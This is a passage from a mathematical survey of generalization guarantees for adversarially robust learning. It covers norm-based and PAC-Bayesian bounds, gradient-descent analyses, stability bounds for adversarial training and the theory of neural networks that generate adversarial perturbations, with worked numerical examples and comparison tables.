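Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, removed both the assumption and the term. Their bound also covers the true worst case, so it doesn't depend on which attack program the developer used. The central inequality carries an ordinary limit on how far the outputs move when the weights move over to the worst-case outputs, much as the intermediate adversarial example does. If no layer has more than $h$ units, the main part of the bound is of order

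$$\frac{(X+\varepsilon)\,L\sqrt{h\ln(Lh)}}{\gamma\sqrt n}\ \prod_js_j\,\Big(\sum_j\frac{\|W_j\|_F^2}{s_j^2}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

This bound equals the ordinary PAC-Bayesian bound with $X+\varepsilon$ in place of $X$. It still has factors for depth and width, but the product now contains spectral norms, which can be much smaller than Frobenius norms. For three $100 \times 100$ identity matrices, the product of the Frobenius norms is 1,000, while the product of the spectral norms is 1. The sum in the bound contributes a factor of only $\sqrt{300}$, or about 17.

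### Covering each layer with sparse matrices

The 2024 paper by Xiao and colleagues removes the explicit factors of width and input dimension, except for logarithmic ones. It uses Maurey sparsification to replace the grid of weights with a cover that can be much smaller.

Suppose the absolute weights of a layer add up to $a$. The layer's matrix is then a weighted average of matrices that each have a single nonzero entry, equal to $a$ or $-a$. Drawing $k$ of these at random and averaging them gives a matrix whose typical Frobenius distance from the original is at most $a/\sqrt k$. A 100-by-100 layer has 20,000 such single-entry matrices, so there are at most $20{,}000^k$ averages of $k$ of them. For $a=2$ and a distance of 0.1, $k=400$ is enough, and the logarithm of the number of averages is about 4,000, compared with about 41,000 for the grid. The number of weights affects this logarithm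 only through the factor $\ln20{,}000$.

Without an attacker, a proof can choose the average to suit the fixed inputs of each layer. Xiao and colleagues instead use a uniform cover, a set of matrices that works for all the inputs an attacker might produce. Their definition lets the choice of matrix vary with the input, but comparing two networks requires a single matrix that works for every input, because the intermediate adversarial example itself depends on which matrix the cover supplies. The averages meet this requirement because a matrix at a small Frobenius distance from the original gives similar outputs for every input of bounded length.

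If $a_j$ now stands for the sum of the absolute weights in layer $j$, the bound on the robust generalization gap is, up to logarithms, of order

$$\frac{X+\varepsilon}{\sqrt n}\ \prod_js_j\,\Big(\sum_j(a_j/s_j)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

Replacing $X+\varepsilon$ with $X$ gives the bound that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky published for ordinary learning in the first version of a 2017 paper. A later version uses a somewhat smaller norm, but its cover depends on the data, so that cover doesn't carry over to attacked inputs.

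The width can still enter through $a_j$. If all 10,000 weights of a layer equal 0.02, its Frobenius norm is 2, but the absolute weights add up to 200. Covering the layer to a distance of 0.1 then takes $k$ = 4 million, and the grid is a far smaller cover. The table below compares the main parts of the bounds for the three-layer network, with every norm equal to 2 and a margin of 1. It omits constants, logarithms and the factor $1/\sqrt n$ that multiplies every entry.

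| Bound | Weights spread evenly | One nonzero weight per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Peeling, without an attacker | 14 | 14 |
| Grid of weights (Frobenius norms) | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| PAC-Bayesian (spectral norms) | 460 | 460 |
| Uniform cover (sums of absolute weights) | 2,900 | 46 |

The uniform cover gives the best of the three robust bounds when a few weights dominate and the worst when the weights are spread evenly. The 2024 paper claims to match the standard bounds, but the comparison is with the ordinary bound that comes from the same kind of cover. The peeling bound for ordinary learning is lower than all the robust bounds in the table, and none of these papers proves a version of it for networks under attack.

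### Bounding only what the attacker adds

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) studies how much an attacker adds to the ordinary loss and complexity. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the largest increase in the loss that the attacker can cause by moving any training input a distance of at most $t$. The certificate is the smallest concave function that is never below $\Delta$. If the attacker can move inputs only a limited distance on average, then by Jensen's inequality the average increase in the loss is at most the certificate's value at that distance. For example, if $\Delta(t) = \sqrt t$, the slope at 0 is infinite, so a bound based on the slope is useless, but the certificate limits the average increase to 0.1 when the average distance is 0.01.

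Chu uses these functions to bound the difference between the adversarial and the ordinary Rademacher complexity, and states that the bound can be independent of the diameter of the inputs and the width and depth of the network. A cruder argument shows why this is plausible. If the attacker can raise each loss by at most $c$, the adversarial complexity exceeds the ordinary one by at most $c/2$, because raising a loss increases the randomly signed average only when that loss's sign is positive, which happens half the time. For the three-layer network, $c$ is at most 8ε, so the attacker adds at most 4ε to the complexity, which is 0.4 at a radius of 0.1 and 0.04 at a radius of 0.01. The size of the network affects this bound only through the sensitivity of the loss to the input.

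For a weak attacker and 50,000 examples, this is far better than the Frobenius-norm theorem, but the added term doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Chu's own worst-case generalization bound does shrink, but slowly, at a rate of about $n^{-1/d}$, like Kim and Kwon's. The ordinary complexity must also be bounded, and for deep networks the usual bounds again contain the product of the norms, because they have to hold for every network in the class, including those that a particular training algorithm would never reach.

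## Networks trained by gradient descent against an exact attacker

Bounds for whole classes also don't show that training finds a good network. For simple networks, an analysis that follows gradient descent step by step can show this, and it has to cover only the networks that training can reach. In this section, ε is the exact attacker's radius and τ is the excess risk that the learner tolerates.

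### A network that stays close to its starting weights

Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, proved that adversarial training can bring the worst-case logistic loss as close as desired to the lowest value any function achieves. Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units,

$$f(W;x)=\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x).$$

The random signs $a_j$ and the scale $s$ stay fixed. Training changes only the vectors $w_j$, whose entries start as independent standard normal numbers. Inputs have length at most 1, before and after the attack, and labels may be noisy. Each iteration finds the worst input for every training example and then takes one gradient step of size η on the average loss.

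In a wide network, the score can change noticeably even though no single unit's weights move far. If the weights of a million units together move a Euclidean distance of 10, a typical unit's weights move by only 0.01, whereas its starting weights have length about $\sqrt d$. Few units then switch between active and inactive on a given input. As long as none switch, the score is linear in the weights, which makes the worst-case loss convex in them.

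The theorem compares training with any reference weights $Z$ at a distance of at most $B$ from the starting weights $W_0$. Training stops once the weights are more than $2B$ from $W_0$, or after $T$ steps if that never happens. The learner keeps the weights $\hat W$ with the lowest training loss up to that point. If $\eta s^2\le1$ and $B$ is at least 1 and at least $\eta s$, then with high probability

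$$R(\hat W)\le\frac{2}{2-\eta s^2}\,R^{(0)}(Z)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{B^2}{\eta T}+\frac{sB\,(d+\sqrt{\varepsilon m})}{\sqrt n}+\frac{sB^{4/3}d^{1/3}}{m^{1/6}}\right).$$

Here $R$ is the expected worst-case logistic loss, and $R^{(0)}$ is the same quantity when the starting weights determine which units are active. The three error terms come from stopping after finitely many steps, using a finite sample, and treating the network as linear in its weights.

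The first error term has a short derivation. Let $x'$ be the worst input for the current weights $W_i$. The loss at $x'$ is convex in the weights, and the loss of $Z$ at $x'$ is at most the worst-case loss of $Z$. The squared length of the gradient is at most $s^2$ times the training loss, because the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 or the loss itself. Expanding one gradient step therefore gives

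$$\|W_{i+1}-Z\|^2\le\|W_i-Z\|^2-2\eta\big(R_n(W_i)-R_n(Z)\big)+\eta^2s^2R_n(W_i).$$

Adding this up over $T$ steps yields

$$(2-\eta s^2)\,\frac1T\sum_{i<T}R_n(W_i)\le2R_n(Z)+\frac{\|W_0-Z\|^2-\|W_T-Z\|^2}{\eta T}.$$

If training runs for all $T$ steps, the last fraction is at most $B^2/(\eta T)$. If it stops early, $W_T$ is more than $2B$ from $W_0$ and so more than $B$ from $Z$, which makes the fraction negative. Either way, the best weights along the path have a training loss close to that of $Z$ or below it. (The inequality ignores units that switch on or off, which the third error term covers.)

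With a weaker attacker, the same steps would bound only the loss that this attacker achieves, and the attack gap would remain. Li and Telgarsky leave open whether training against projected gradient descent could still give a guarantee against the true worst case.

### The sampling error near the start

To get from training losses to robust risks, the proof needs a Rademacher bound for the linearised networks within a distance $B$ of $W_0$. It uses this bound once for the trained network and once for $Z$, with the optimization argument in between. The score under attack is the score on the original input plus whatever the attacker adds. A known bound covers the first part. For the second, Li and Telgarsky limit how much an attack can change the pattern of active units, and then cover the set of possible weights. The complexity is at most

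$$\frac{sB}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+c\,\big(1+\sqrt{m\ln(mn/c^2)}\big)\Big),$$

where $c$ is close to $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}+\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ for very wide networks.

With a million examples, 1,000 units, $sB=1$ and ε = 0.1, the complexity without an attacker is at most 0.001, and the attacker adds at most 0.155. The full bound on the generalization gap also has a term that is proportional to $d$ and does not depend on the attacker. For $d=100$ this term is about 1,460, and it falls below 1 only at about 2 trillion examples. The bound avoids the product of layer norms from the previous section, but its constants are too large for it to be useful at ordinary sample sizes.

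Adding units therefore makes the linear approximation more accurate but increases the sampling error under attack. For a result within order τ of the optimum, the theorem requires the following settings, where $C$ measures the complexity of an infinitely wide network that is already within τ. The table omits constants, logarithms and the input dimension, and the example uses $C=1$, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1.

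| Quantity | Order | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scale $s$ | $\tau$ | 0.1 |
| Step size η | $1/\tau$ | 10 |
| Steps $T$ | $C^2/\tau^2$ | 100 |
| Width $m$ | $C^8/\tau^8$ | 100 million |
| Examples $n$ | $\max(1,\varepsilon m)\,C^2/\tau^2$ | 1 billion |

Without an attacker, the last entry would be 100. With an attacker, the sample size grows as $(C/\tau)^{10}$, so halving $\tau$ multiplies it by at least 1,024, and by more if a closer approximation needs a larger $C$.

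The learner also has to know $C$ to decide when to stop, though Li and Telgarsky suggest using held-out data to choose the stopping point in practice. In a second version of the result, all the settings depend only on the sample size $n$. For a million examples, they are 1,000 units, a million steps, $s=0.1$ and η = 10. As $n$ grows, the risk converges to the optimum, but the theorem gives no rate.

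Mądry and colleagues had found that wider networks do better under attack, and that small ones could end up always predicting the same class. Li and Telgarsky suggest that a robust classifier may need a larger network to represent it, so the gain from a larger network could outweigh its higher sampling error.

### What "optimal" means here

The comparison covers every measurable function, not just networks of the same size. Li and Telgarsky first show that continuous functions can get as close to the lowest worst-case loss as measurable ones. An infinitely wide network can then approximate a near-optimal continuous function, and a finite network can approximate the infinite one. That finite network supplies the reference weights $Z$.

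However, the optimum is for the logistic loss, and the section on equilibria showed that a classifier can be nearly optimal for a convex loss and still have a robust risk of 1. The classifier in that example assigns a score of $s$ to points to the right of 0 and $-s$ to all others. Raising the threshold on the score from 0 to just above $s$ makes the classifier constant, which gives it the optimal robust risk of 1/2.

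This repair works in general. Li and Telgarsky write the worst-case convex loss as an integral over thresholds, where each threshold contributes a robust risk with its own weights for the two kinds of error. If the integral is close to its minimum, some threshold must work well for the ordinary 0-1 loss. For the logistic loss, the best threshold satisfies

$$\text{excess robust risk}\le1.23\,\sqrt{\text{excess worst-case logistic loss}}.$$

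An excess robust risk of 5 points thus requires an excess logistic loss of about 0.0017. Because of the square root, halving the tolerated excess robust risk requires cutting the excess logistic loss to a quarter, which multiplies the sample size by at least a million under the tenth power above.

The near-initialisation argument applies to any data distribution, but it is simple because it requires the hidden units to change little during training. Networks that learn useful features have to move farther from their initial weights.

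### Learning the relevant directions first

In a multi-index model, the label depends on the input only through $k$ directions, with $k$ much smaller than the input dimension $d$. Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, study regression in this model with squared loss. The attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. If the label and the coordinates along the $k$ directions are jointly independent of the remaining coordinates, an optimal robust predictor can ignore the rest.

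To prove this, take any predictor $f$ and average it over the irrelevant coordinates to get a predictor $h$. Consider an attacker who moves the input only along the relevant directions and chooses the move using only the relevant coordinates and the label. For any such attack, the expected squared loss of $f$ equals that of $h$ plus the variance that the irrelevant coordinates cause in $f$. So $f$ does at least as badly as $h$ against this restricted attacker. The restriction makes no difference for $h$, because $h$ does not depend on the irrelevant coordinates.

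For example, suppose the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, the label is $x_1$, and ε = 1. The predictor $x_1+x_2/2$ has a worst-case loss of 2.39. Averaging over $x_2$ gives the predictor $x_1$, whose worst-case loss is 1. The predictor $x_1/2$ has a lower worst-case loss of 0.90. Robustness therefore changes how the predictor should use $x_1$, but it does not make $x_2$ useful.

Training can therefore proceed in two phases. The first phase uses ordinary training, without an attacker, to learn the relevant directions in the first layer. The second phase freezes that layer, draws random biases, and fits the second layer to minimise the worst-case training loss.

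The second phase doesn't need more examples as $d$ grows. Each hidden unit computes $w_j\cdot x$ with a weight vector of length 1, so the attacker can change this number by at most ε, whatever $d$ is. The complexity of the second layer then depends on ε, the size of its weights and the logarithm of the number of units. The number of units doesn't have to depend on $d$, because the units only have to approximate a function of $k$ variables.

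How many examples this takes depends on the predictors the learner competes with. For quadratic functions, ReLU units and ε up to 1, the second phase needs on the order of $1/\tau^2$ examples, or 100 for τ = 0.1. For a broad class of functions with a limited rate of change, the explicit exponents give at least $1/\tau^{12}$ when $k$ is 1 or 2, or a trillion for the same τ. The sample size can therefore be very large even though it does not depend on $d$. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues expect that a more careful analysis could improve the dependence on τ.

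The number of examples needed in the first phase depends on $d$. With standard normal inputs, if a polynomial depends on only one direction of the input, known gradient methods find that direction to accuracy $\zeta$ from about $d/\zeta^2$ examples. If the polynomial depends on several directions and meets a further condition, they need about $d^2+d/\zeta^2$ examples. For $d=1{,}000$, the $d^2$ term alone is a million.

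Ordinary learning also has to find the directions, so the authors conclude that robust learning is statistically about as easy. This holds for attacks of bounded strength, but the constant factors can be large. The second phase needs more accurate directions as ε grows beyond 1. In the quadratic case with ReLU units, a radius of 2 multiplies the $d/\zeta^2$ part of the bound by 256.

The irrelevant coordinates must be independent of the relevant ones. Suppose the label is $x_1$ and a second feature is almost a copy of $x_1$. The weights (1/2, 1/2) then predict nearly as well as (1, 0), but their length is 0.71 instead of 1, so a Euclidean attack changes the prediction less. The best robust predictor therefore uses a feature that ordinary learning could ignore.

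The result also fails for an attacker who may change every feature by up to ε. If ε is small, the best robust weights come from reducing the size of every weight by the same amount, even when the features are independent and the label is linear. Subtracting 0.1 turns (0.8, 0.6) into (0.7, 0.5), which points in a different direction. So the theorem doesn't conflict with Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound, which grows with $d$ and applies to attacks on every feature.

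The guarantee also assumes that the learner solves the second phase exactly. The worst-case loss is convex in the second-layer weights, but finding the worst input is hard and has no formula. In experiments with 100 features and 100 units, the authors used gradient attacks instead. Starting from directions found by ordinary training gave a considerably lower test loss under attack than training all layers adversarially from random weights. Every step used fresh examples, so overfitting to a fixed training set can't explain the difference.

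### Replacing one training example

Algorithmic stability can bound the generalization gap without covering a set of networks. It measures how much the trained model's loss can change when one training example is replaced and the algorithm's random choices stay the same. The expected generalization gap is at most this change, because the replaced example serves as a test example for the model trained without it.

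Hardt, Recht and Singer showed in 2016 that the weights of the two runs move apart slowly in ordinary training with a smooth convex loss. A sufficiently small gradient step on the same example never increases the distance between them. The distance grows only when a step uses the replaced example, which happens with probability $1/n$. If the loss has slope at most $L$ in the weights, such a step of size $\eta$ adds at most $2\eta L$, so the expected distance after $T$ steps is at most $2\eta LT/n$.

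Under attack, a gradient step on an example that both runs share can also move their weights further apart. Suppose the input is 0, the label is +1, and the score is $wx$. The attacker moves the input to −ε if $w$ is positive and to ε if $w$ is negative, so the worst-case logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{\varepsilon|w|})$. Its slope jumps from −ε/2 to ε/2 at $w=0$. If one run has $w$ just above 0 and the other just below, one step of size η moves them past each other and leaves them about ηε apart.

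Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, bound the size of such jumps in general. The gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient at the worst input. For two weight vectors $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the worst inputs may differ, but both lie within ε of the original, so they are at most 2ε apart. If the ordinary gradient changes at rate at most $L_\theta$ with the weights and $L_z$ with the input, the two worst-case gradients differ by at most

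$$L_\theta\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2L_z\varepsilon.$$

For a convex loss and steps of size at most $1/L_\theta$, the first part doesn't push the runs apart. The second can add up to $2\eta L_z\varepsilon$ at every step, on every example. Adding up the steps and multiplying by $L$ gives

$$\text{expected generalization gap}\le L\Big(2L_z\varepsilon+\frac{2L}{n}\Big)\eta T.$$

With $L=L_z=1$, η = 0.01, 1,000 steps, 50,000 examples and ε = 0.03, the ordinary term is 0.0004 and the attack term is 0.6, and more data reduces only the ordinary term.

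In 2021, Xing, Song and Cheng used a different bound, treating the worst-case loss as a general non-smooth function. Bassily and colleagues had shown that, for such functions, the distance between the runs grows as $\sqrt T$ even on shared examples. That bound doesn't depend on ε, so it stays large even when the attack is very weak. Farnia and Ozdaglar obtained the ordinary rate the same year by assuming that the attacker's problem is strongly concave. The worst input then changes smoothly with the weights and the jumps disappear, but real attacks on networks don't satisfy this assumption. The table compares bounds on the distance between the two runs for the same example, omitting the remaining constants.

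| Result | Order of the distance | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farnia and Ozdaglar | $L\eta T/n$ | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Xing and colleagues | $L\eta\sqrt T+L\eta T/n$ | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Xiao and colleagues | $2L_z\varepsilon\eta T+L\eta T/n$ | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The newer bound is better for weak attacks and short training runs, and the older one is better otherwise. At ε = 0.03, the two bounds are equal at about 280 steps. Xiao and colleagues also proved that for some functions whose gradients have jumps of this size, the attack term grows at least as fast as $\varepsilon\eta\sqrt T$. The true growth for such functions is between $\sqrt T$ and $T$.

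An attack term that doesn't shrink with $n$ could still be an artefact of the proof method, because two runs can end with quite different weights and both generalise well. In the example, the weights can't move farther than $\eta TL=10$ from their starting point. For linear classifiers that start at zero, with inputs of length at most 1 and a Euclidean attack, the earlier Rademacher bound then limits the expected gap to about 0.09, and this limit shrinks as the sample grows.

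### Remedies for instability

The stability bound grows with training time while the optimization error falls, so it suggests stopping early. If the starting weights are a distance $D$ from the best ones, Xiao and colleagues bound the sum of the two errors by

$$L\Big(2L_z\varepsilon+\frac{2L}{n}\Big)\eta T+\frac{D^2}{\eta T}+L^2\eta.$$

With $D=1$ and the other numbers as before, the best stopping time is about 410 steps under attack and 15,800 without. The bound at those times is 0.50 under attack and 0.02 without. These results agree qualitatively with robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack falls on new data while still rising on the training set. However, the bound is too loose to predict when the fall begins.

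Averaging the weights over the whole run halves the stability bound and leaves the optimization bound unchanged, because the limit on the distance between the two runs is on average half its final value. Cyclic step sizes, which rise from zero to a peak and fall back, help only if they allow fewer steps, since the bound depends on the sum of the step sizes. A strongly convex loss helps more, because each step then brings the two runs closer together and the bound stops growing with $T$, although a term proportional to ε remains.

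Xing and colleagues injected noise into training to counter the non-smoothness of the adversarial loss. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) uses the fact that this loss is weakly convex even for networks, provided their ordinary loss is smooth. Weakly convex means that adding a large enough quadratic makes the loss convex. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) derives bounds that depend on the data distribution, so they can describe the effect of tampering with the training data.

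For non-convex losses, the guarantee of Xiao and colleagues is much weaker. Even with step sizes that shrink as $1/t$, the attack term grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$. If all the constants are 1 and ε = 0.03, this term exceeds 1 after 17 steps. For deep networks, stability may therefore explain why robustness on new data deteriorates, but it does not give a useful sample size.

Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extended the convex bound to $K$ agents with $N$ examples each. Every agent takes a gradient step on one of its own attacked examples and then averages its weights with those of its neighbours in a network. Averaging doesn't increase the distance between two runs, so the earlier argument still works, and the gap for each agent is at most

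$$2L\Big(L_z\varepsilon+\frac{L}{KN}\Big)\eta T.$$

Adding agents reduces the second term but not the first. The bound is the same for every communication graph, even one with no links. This is possible because the bound compares an agent's risk with its loss on all agents' training data, most of which an isolated agent has never used.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the prediction on logistic regression with ten agents, ten examples per agent and 200 features. The model is linear, so the attacker was exact. The gap grew with ε and the number of steps, consistent with the bound. It was smaller when all the agents were connected than when they were isolated, a difference the bound doesn't capture.

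## An attacker that is itself a trained network

Most of the guarantees so far assume an exact attacker, but real attackers search separately for each input, with no proof that they find the worst perturbation. Another option is to train a second network to produce the attacks and to bound how far they fall short of the worst ones. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) bounds this gap together with the sampling error. The bound's rate is slow for high-dimensional data, and several of its conditions fail even in simple examples. In this section, ε is the attacker's radius.

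### Networks that generate attacks

A gradient attack starts a new search for every input. In Haldar and Song's comparison, projected gradient descent took 50 steps from each of 10 starting points, or 500 gradient computations per input. Once trained, an attack network needs only a single pass per input and no access to the classifier.

Researchers had already built such networks by 2018, when Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer published adversarial transformation networks and AdvGAN appeared. AdvGAN trains a generator to raise the classifier's loss while another network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish altered images from real ones. A penalty discourages perturbations longer than ε. If the penalty rises faster than the generator's objective can, exceeding ε never benefits the generator.

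Haldar and Song present AdvGAN as a special case of their framework. Its objective does fit, but the discriminator's part of the loss depends on the whole distribution of altered images. Their result about the worst attack on a single input therefore doesn't carry over directly. The framework itself is close to one that Bose and colleagues had defined in 2020 in *Adversarial Example Games*. An attack is a function $\lambda$ that maps each labelled example to a perturbation of length at most ε, and the two players solve

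$$\min_f\max_\lambda\ \mathbb E\big[\ell\big(f(x+\lambda(x,y)),y\big)\big].$$

If the attacker may use any function, it can pick the worst perturbation of every example, so the inner maximum equals the robust risk. A network can compute only some functions, so it may fall short of that maximum if the worst attack is too complex for it to approximate.

The worst attack on a linear model is simple. If the prediction is $wx$ for a single feature $x$ and the loss is the squared error, the worst attack moves $x$ by ε in whichever direction pushes the prediction further from the label. This shift is constant while the prediction is too high, has the opposite sign while the prediction is too low, and jumps where the prediction equals the label.

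### The worst attack as the end of a path

For other classifiers, Haldar and Song construct the attack by following the loss uphill. Let $F(x')=\ell(f(x'),y)$ be the loss at the altered input $x'$. The path starts at the original input and obeys

$$\frac{dx'}{dt}=P(x')\,\nabla F(x').$$

Inside the perturbation set, $P$ has no effect, and the input moves along the gradient. At the edge, $P$ removes the part of the gradient that would carry the input outside. If the limit is on each feature, a feature stops when it reaches its limit and the others keep moving. If the limit is on Euclidean distance, the input slides along the surface of the ball. The loss changes along the path at a rate equal to the squared length of the projected gradient, so it never falls.

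The path could get stuck at a saddle point, where the loss is at a maximum in some directions and a minimum in others, so the construction adds a small push near each one. The attack $\lambda(x,y)$ is the end of the path minus its start. Projected gradient descent follows the same path in discrete steps, and the fast one-step attack covers it in a single full-size step.

The paper's first theorem states that this attack is the worst one in the perturbation set. It assumes that the loss has finitely many critical points (points where the gradient is zero), that any two are at least ε apart, and that the loss curves up or down in every direction at each one. However, the proof only checks the first- and second-order conditions for a constrained maximum. These establish that no nearby input has a higher loss, but an input elsewhere in the set still could.

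For example, the loss $F(x)=3x^2-x^3$ on a line has a minimum at 0 and a peak at 2, so it meets all the conditions. With a radius of 1, the path from $x=0.1$ goes right and ends at 1.1, where the loss is 2.30. The loss is higher, 3.16, at −0.9, which is also within reach. The worst attack switches from left to right at about 0.18, but the path switches at 0, so it goes the wrong way for every input in between.

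Random starting points largely solve this problem. For $x=0.1$, 45% of the allowed starting points are to the left of 0, and ten random starts all miss them with probability about 0.3%. Projected gradient descent with restarts can therefore be stronger than the supposedly ideal attack it approximates.

Another flaw in the published formula is that it keeps a feature at its limit even if the gradient later points back into the allowed range, so the path may not end at even a local maximum. A standard projection would let the feature move back.

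The theorem's conditions on critical points also exclude linear regression with two or more features, even though the worst attack there has a simple formula. The squared error is zero on a whole line or plane of inputs, which makes every point there a critical point with a flat direction. The conditions also exclude any classifier that ignores some direction of the input and whose loss has a critical point, because the loss is then flat in that direction.

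### Smooth pieces with jumps between them

An attack network can imitate the path's end point only if that point changes in an orderly way with the input. In the example, the path gives

$$\lambda(x)=\begin{cases}-1&\text{for }x<0,\\ 1&\text{for }0<x\le1,\\ 2-x&\text{for }1<x\le3.\end{cases}$$

Two nearby inputs that climb towards the same peak stay close together, because the solution of a smooth differential equation depends smoothly on its starting point. Two inputs on opposite sides of a valley move apart, which causes the jump at 0. Haldar and Song divide the input space into basins, each containing the inputs whose unrestricted paths lead to the same critical point. They state that inside each basin, the attack is as smooth as the gradient of the loss.

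This isn't quite right, because the basin of the peak at 2 contains every positive input, and inside that basin the attack has a kink at 1, where the peak first comes within reach. We can repair the argument by treating the kink as another boundary, since the next step allows any division into pieces.

In that step, the number β measures the attack's smoothness. For β = 1, the attack changes at a bounded rate within each piece, and for β = 2, its first derivatives do too. The data have dimension $d$ if the number of cubes of side γ needed to cover them grows as $\gamma^{-d}$. For data on a smooth surface, $d$ is the dimension of the surface, however many features each input has.

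To approximate the attack to accuracy η, Haldar and Song combine results on ReLU networks as follows:

1. Cover the data with cubes whose side is proportional to $\eta^{1/\beta}$. This takes on the order of $\eta^{-d/\beta}$ cubes.
2. On each cube that lies within a single piece, replace the attack with its Taylor polynomial at the centre. The smoothness of the attack keeps the error below η.
3. Build a ReLU network that computes all these polynomials and switches each one off outside its own cube and a narrow margin. The number of weights is proportional to the number of cubes.
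4. Give up on the cubes that touch a boundary between pieces. Together, they occupy a share of the input space proportional to their side, $\eta^{1/\beta}$.

The last step is necessary because a ReLU network is continuous. In the example, it has to pass through an attack of 0 somewhere between −1 and 1. An input near 0 would then hardly move, and its loss would stay near 0, although the worst attack would raise it to about 4.

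With two-dimensional data, an accuracy of 0.01 and β = 1, the construction uses about 10,000 cubes and leaves out about 1% of the space, apart from constants. With β = 2, it uses 100 cubes but leaves out 10%. A smoother attack takes fewer cubes to approximate within its pieces, but those cubes are larger and leave more of the space near the boundaries uncovered.

The proof treats the neglected share of the space as the neglected share of the data. This is safe if the data have a bounded density. If they lie on a surface of lower dimension, the whole surface could coincide with a boundary, and the network would fail on all of it. This is unlikely, but the theorem needs a condition that rules it out.

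### The rate for both players

The main theorem gives both players networks that grow with the sample size $n$. For every classifier network, the attacker finds an attack network that nearly maximises the training loss. The learner then picks the classifier with nearly the lowest loss under these attacks. Let $d_f$ and $\beta_f$ be the data dimension and smoothness for the best robust classifier, and $d_\lambda$ and $\beta_\lambda$ the same quantities for the attacks. For any number

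$$r>\max\Big(\frac{d_f}{\beta_f},\ \frac{d_\lambda}{\beta_\lambda}\Big),$$

the excess robust risk of the trained classifier shrinks faster than $n^{-2/(2+r)}$. The attack gap on new data also shrinks faster than this, for all classifier networks at once.

The theorem adapts a result from *Adversarial Estimators* (Metzger, 2022), which develops a general theory of estimators that minimise a loss while an adversary maximises it. The exponent comes from balancing two errors. A network with $W$ weights approximates the ideal function to within about $W^{-1/r}$, and under the theorem's conditions the resulting loss is the square of this, $W^{-2/r}$. Estimating $W$ weights from $n$ examples adds an error of about $W/n$. The two errors are equal when $W=n^{r/(r+2)}$. With $r=10$ and a million examples, the network has about 100,000 weights and both errors are about 0.1, apart from constants and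 logarithms.

For $r=10$ the rate is $n^{-1/6}$. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes $10^6$ times as much data.

| $r$ | Rate | Data needed for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 times as much |
| 4 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times |
| 10 | $n^{-1/6}$ | 1 million times |
| 20 | $n^{-1/11}$ | 100 billion times |

The attacker often determines $r$, because its path follows the gradient of the loss, which has one fewer derivative than the loss. If ten-dimensional data require a classifier with smoothness 2, the classifier's ratio is 5, but the attack has smoothness 1 and a ratio of 10. Reducing the error tenfold then takes about a million times as much data. With an exact attacker, only the classifier's ratio would matter, and the same reduction would take about 3,200 times as much. The theorem gives no constants, so it describes how fast the error falls but not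 how many examples are needed to reach a given error.

A result for regression shows that part of this cost is unavoidable. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, derived the best rate that any method can guarantee when the true function has smoothness β and the inputs fill a $d$-dimensional cube. For squared error it is of order

$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

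The second term, which comes from sampling, equals $n^{-2/(2+r)}$ with $r=d/\beta$. It is the same without an attacker, so the slow rate reflects the ordinary difficulty of learning a smooth function in many dimensions. The first term comes from the attack. It appears because Peng and Yang compare the prediction at the altered input with the true value at the original one, so even a learner who knew the function exactly would make this error. Haldar and Song compare with the best robust classifier, so their excess risk has no such term. For $d=20$, $\beta=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first term is about 0.01, and the second takes about $10^{12}$ examples to fall to the same level.

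The method that reaches the optimal rate trains without an attacker. It divides the cube into small cells and fits a polynomial to the data near the centre of each, widening that neighbourhood to at least ε when the attack is strong. The guarantee holds for every attack within the radius, so there is no attack gap. Peng and Yang leave open whether adversarial training can match this method.

### Where the conditions fail

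Haldar and Song assume that their class of attacks is compact when distance is measured by the largest difference between two attacks. It isn't, because a compact class has a finite covering number at every distance and theirs doesn't. For every threshold $t$, the class contains the attack that moves the first feature by −ε below $t$ and by +ε above it. Any two of these attacks differ by 2ε somewhere, however close their thresholds, so no finite set of attacks comes close to all of them. Metzger's general rate theorem uses only covers of the networks and doesn't require the class of attacks to be compact, so the rate may hold without this assumption.

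The square in $W^{-2/r}$ is a more serious problem, because it requires that an attack network that is off by a small distance $h$ loses only about $h^2$ in damage. This is true at a peak, where the loss is flat. In the running example, stopping 0.01 short of the peak at 2 reduces the damage by 0.0003. But an input at 0.5 can only be moved as far as 1.5, the edge of its perturbation set, where the loss is still rising. Stopping 0.01 short there reduces the damage by 0.023. Attacks on linear classifiers always end at the edge, so the condition fails for them too.

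The theorem also undercounts the neglected inputs. If they have probability $p$, their contribution to the lost damage is typically proportional to $p$, and Metzger's corresponding condition uses $p$ itself. Haldar and Song use $p^{2\beta}$ instead. With $p$ = 1% and β = 2, this is one in 100 million. We can rebalance the errors with weaker conditions, here for $d=20$ and β = 2, which makes $r$ about 10:

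| Condition on the attack | Rate | Data needed for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $n^{-1/6}$ | $10^6$ times as much |
| Lost damage proportional to $h$ | $n^{-1/11}$ | $10^{11}$ times |
| Lost damage also proportional to $p$ | $n^{-1/21}$ | $10^{21}$ times |

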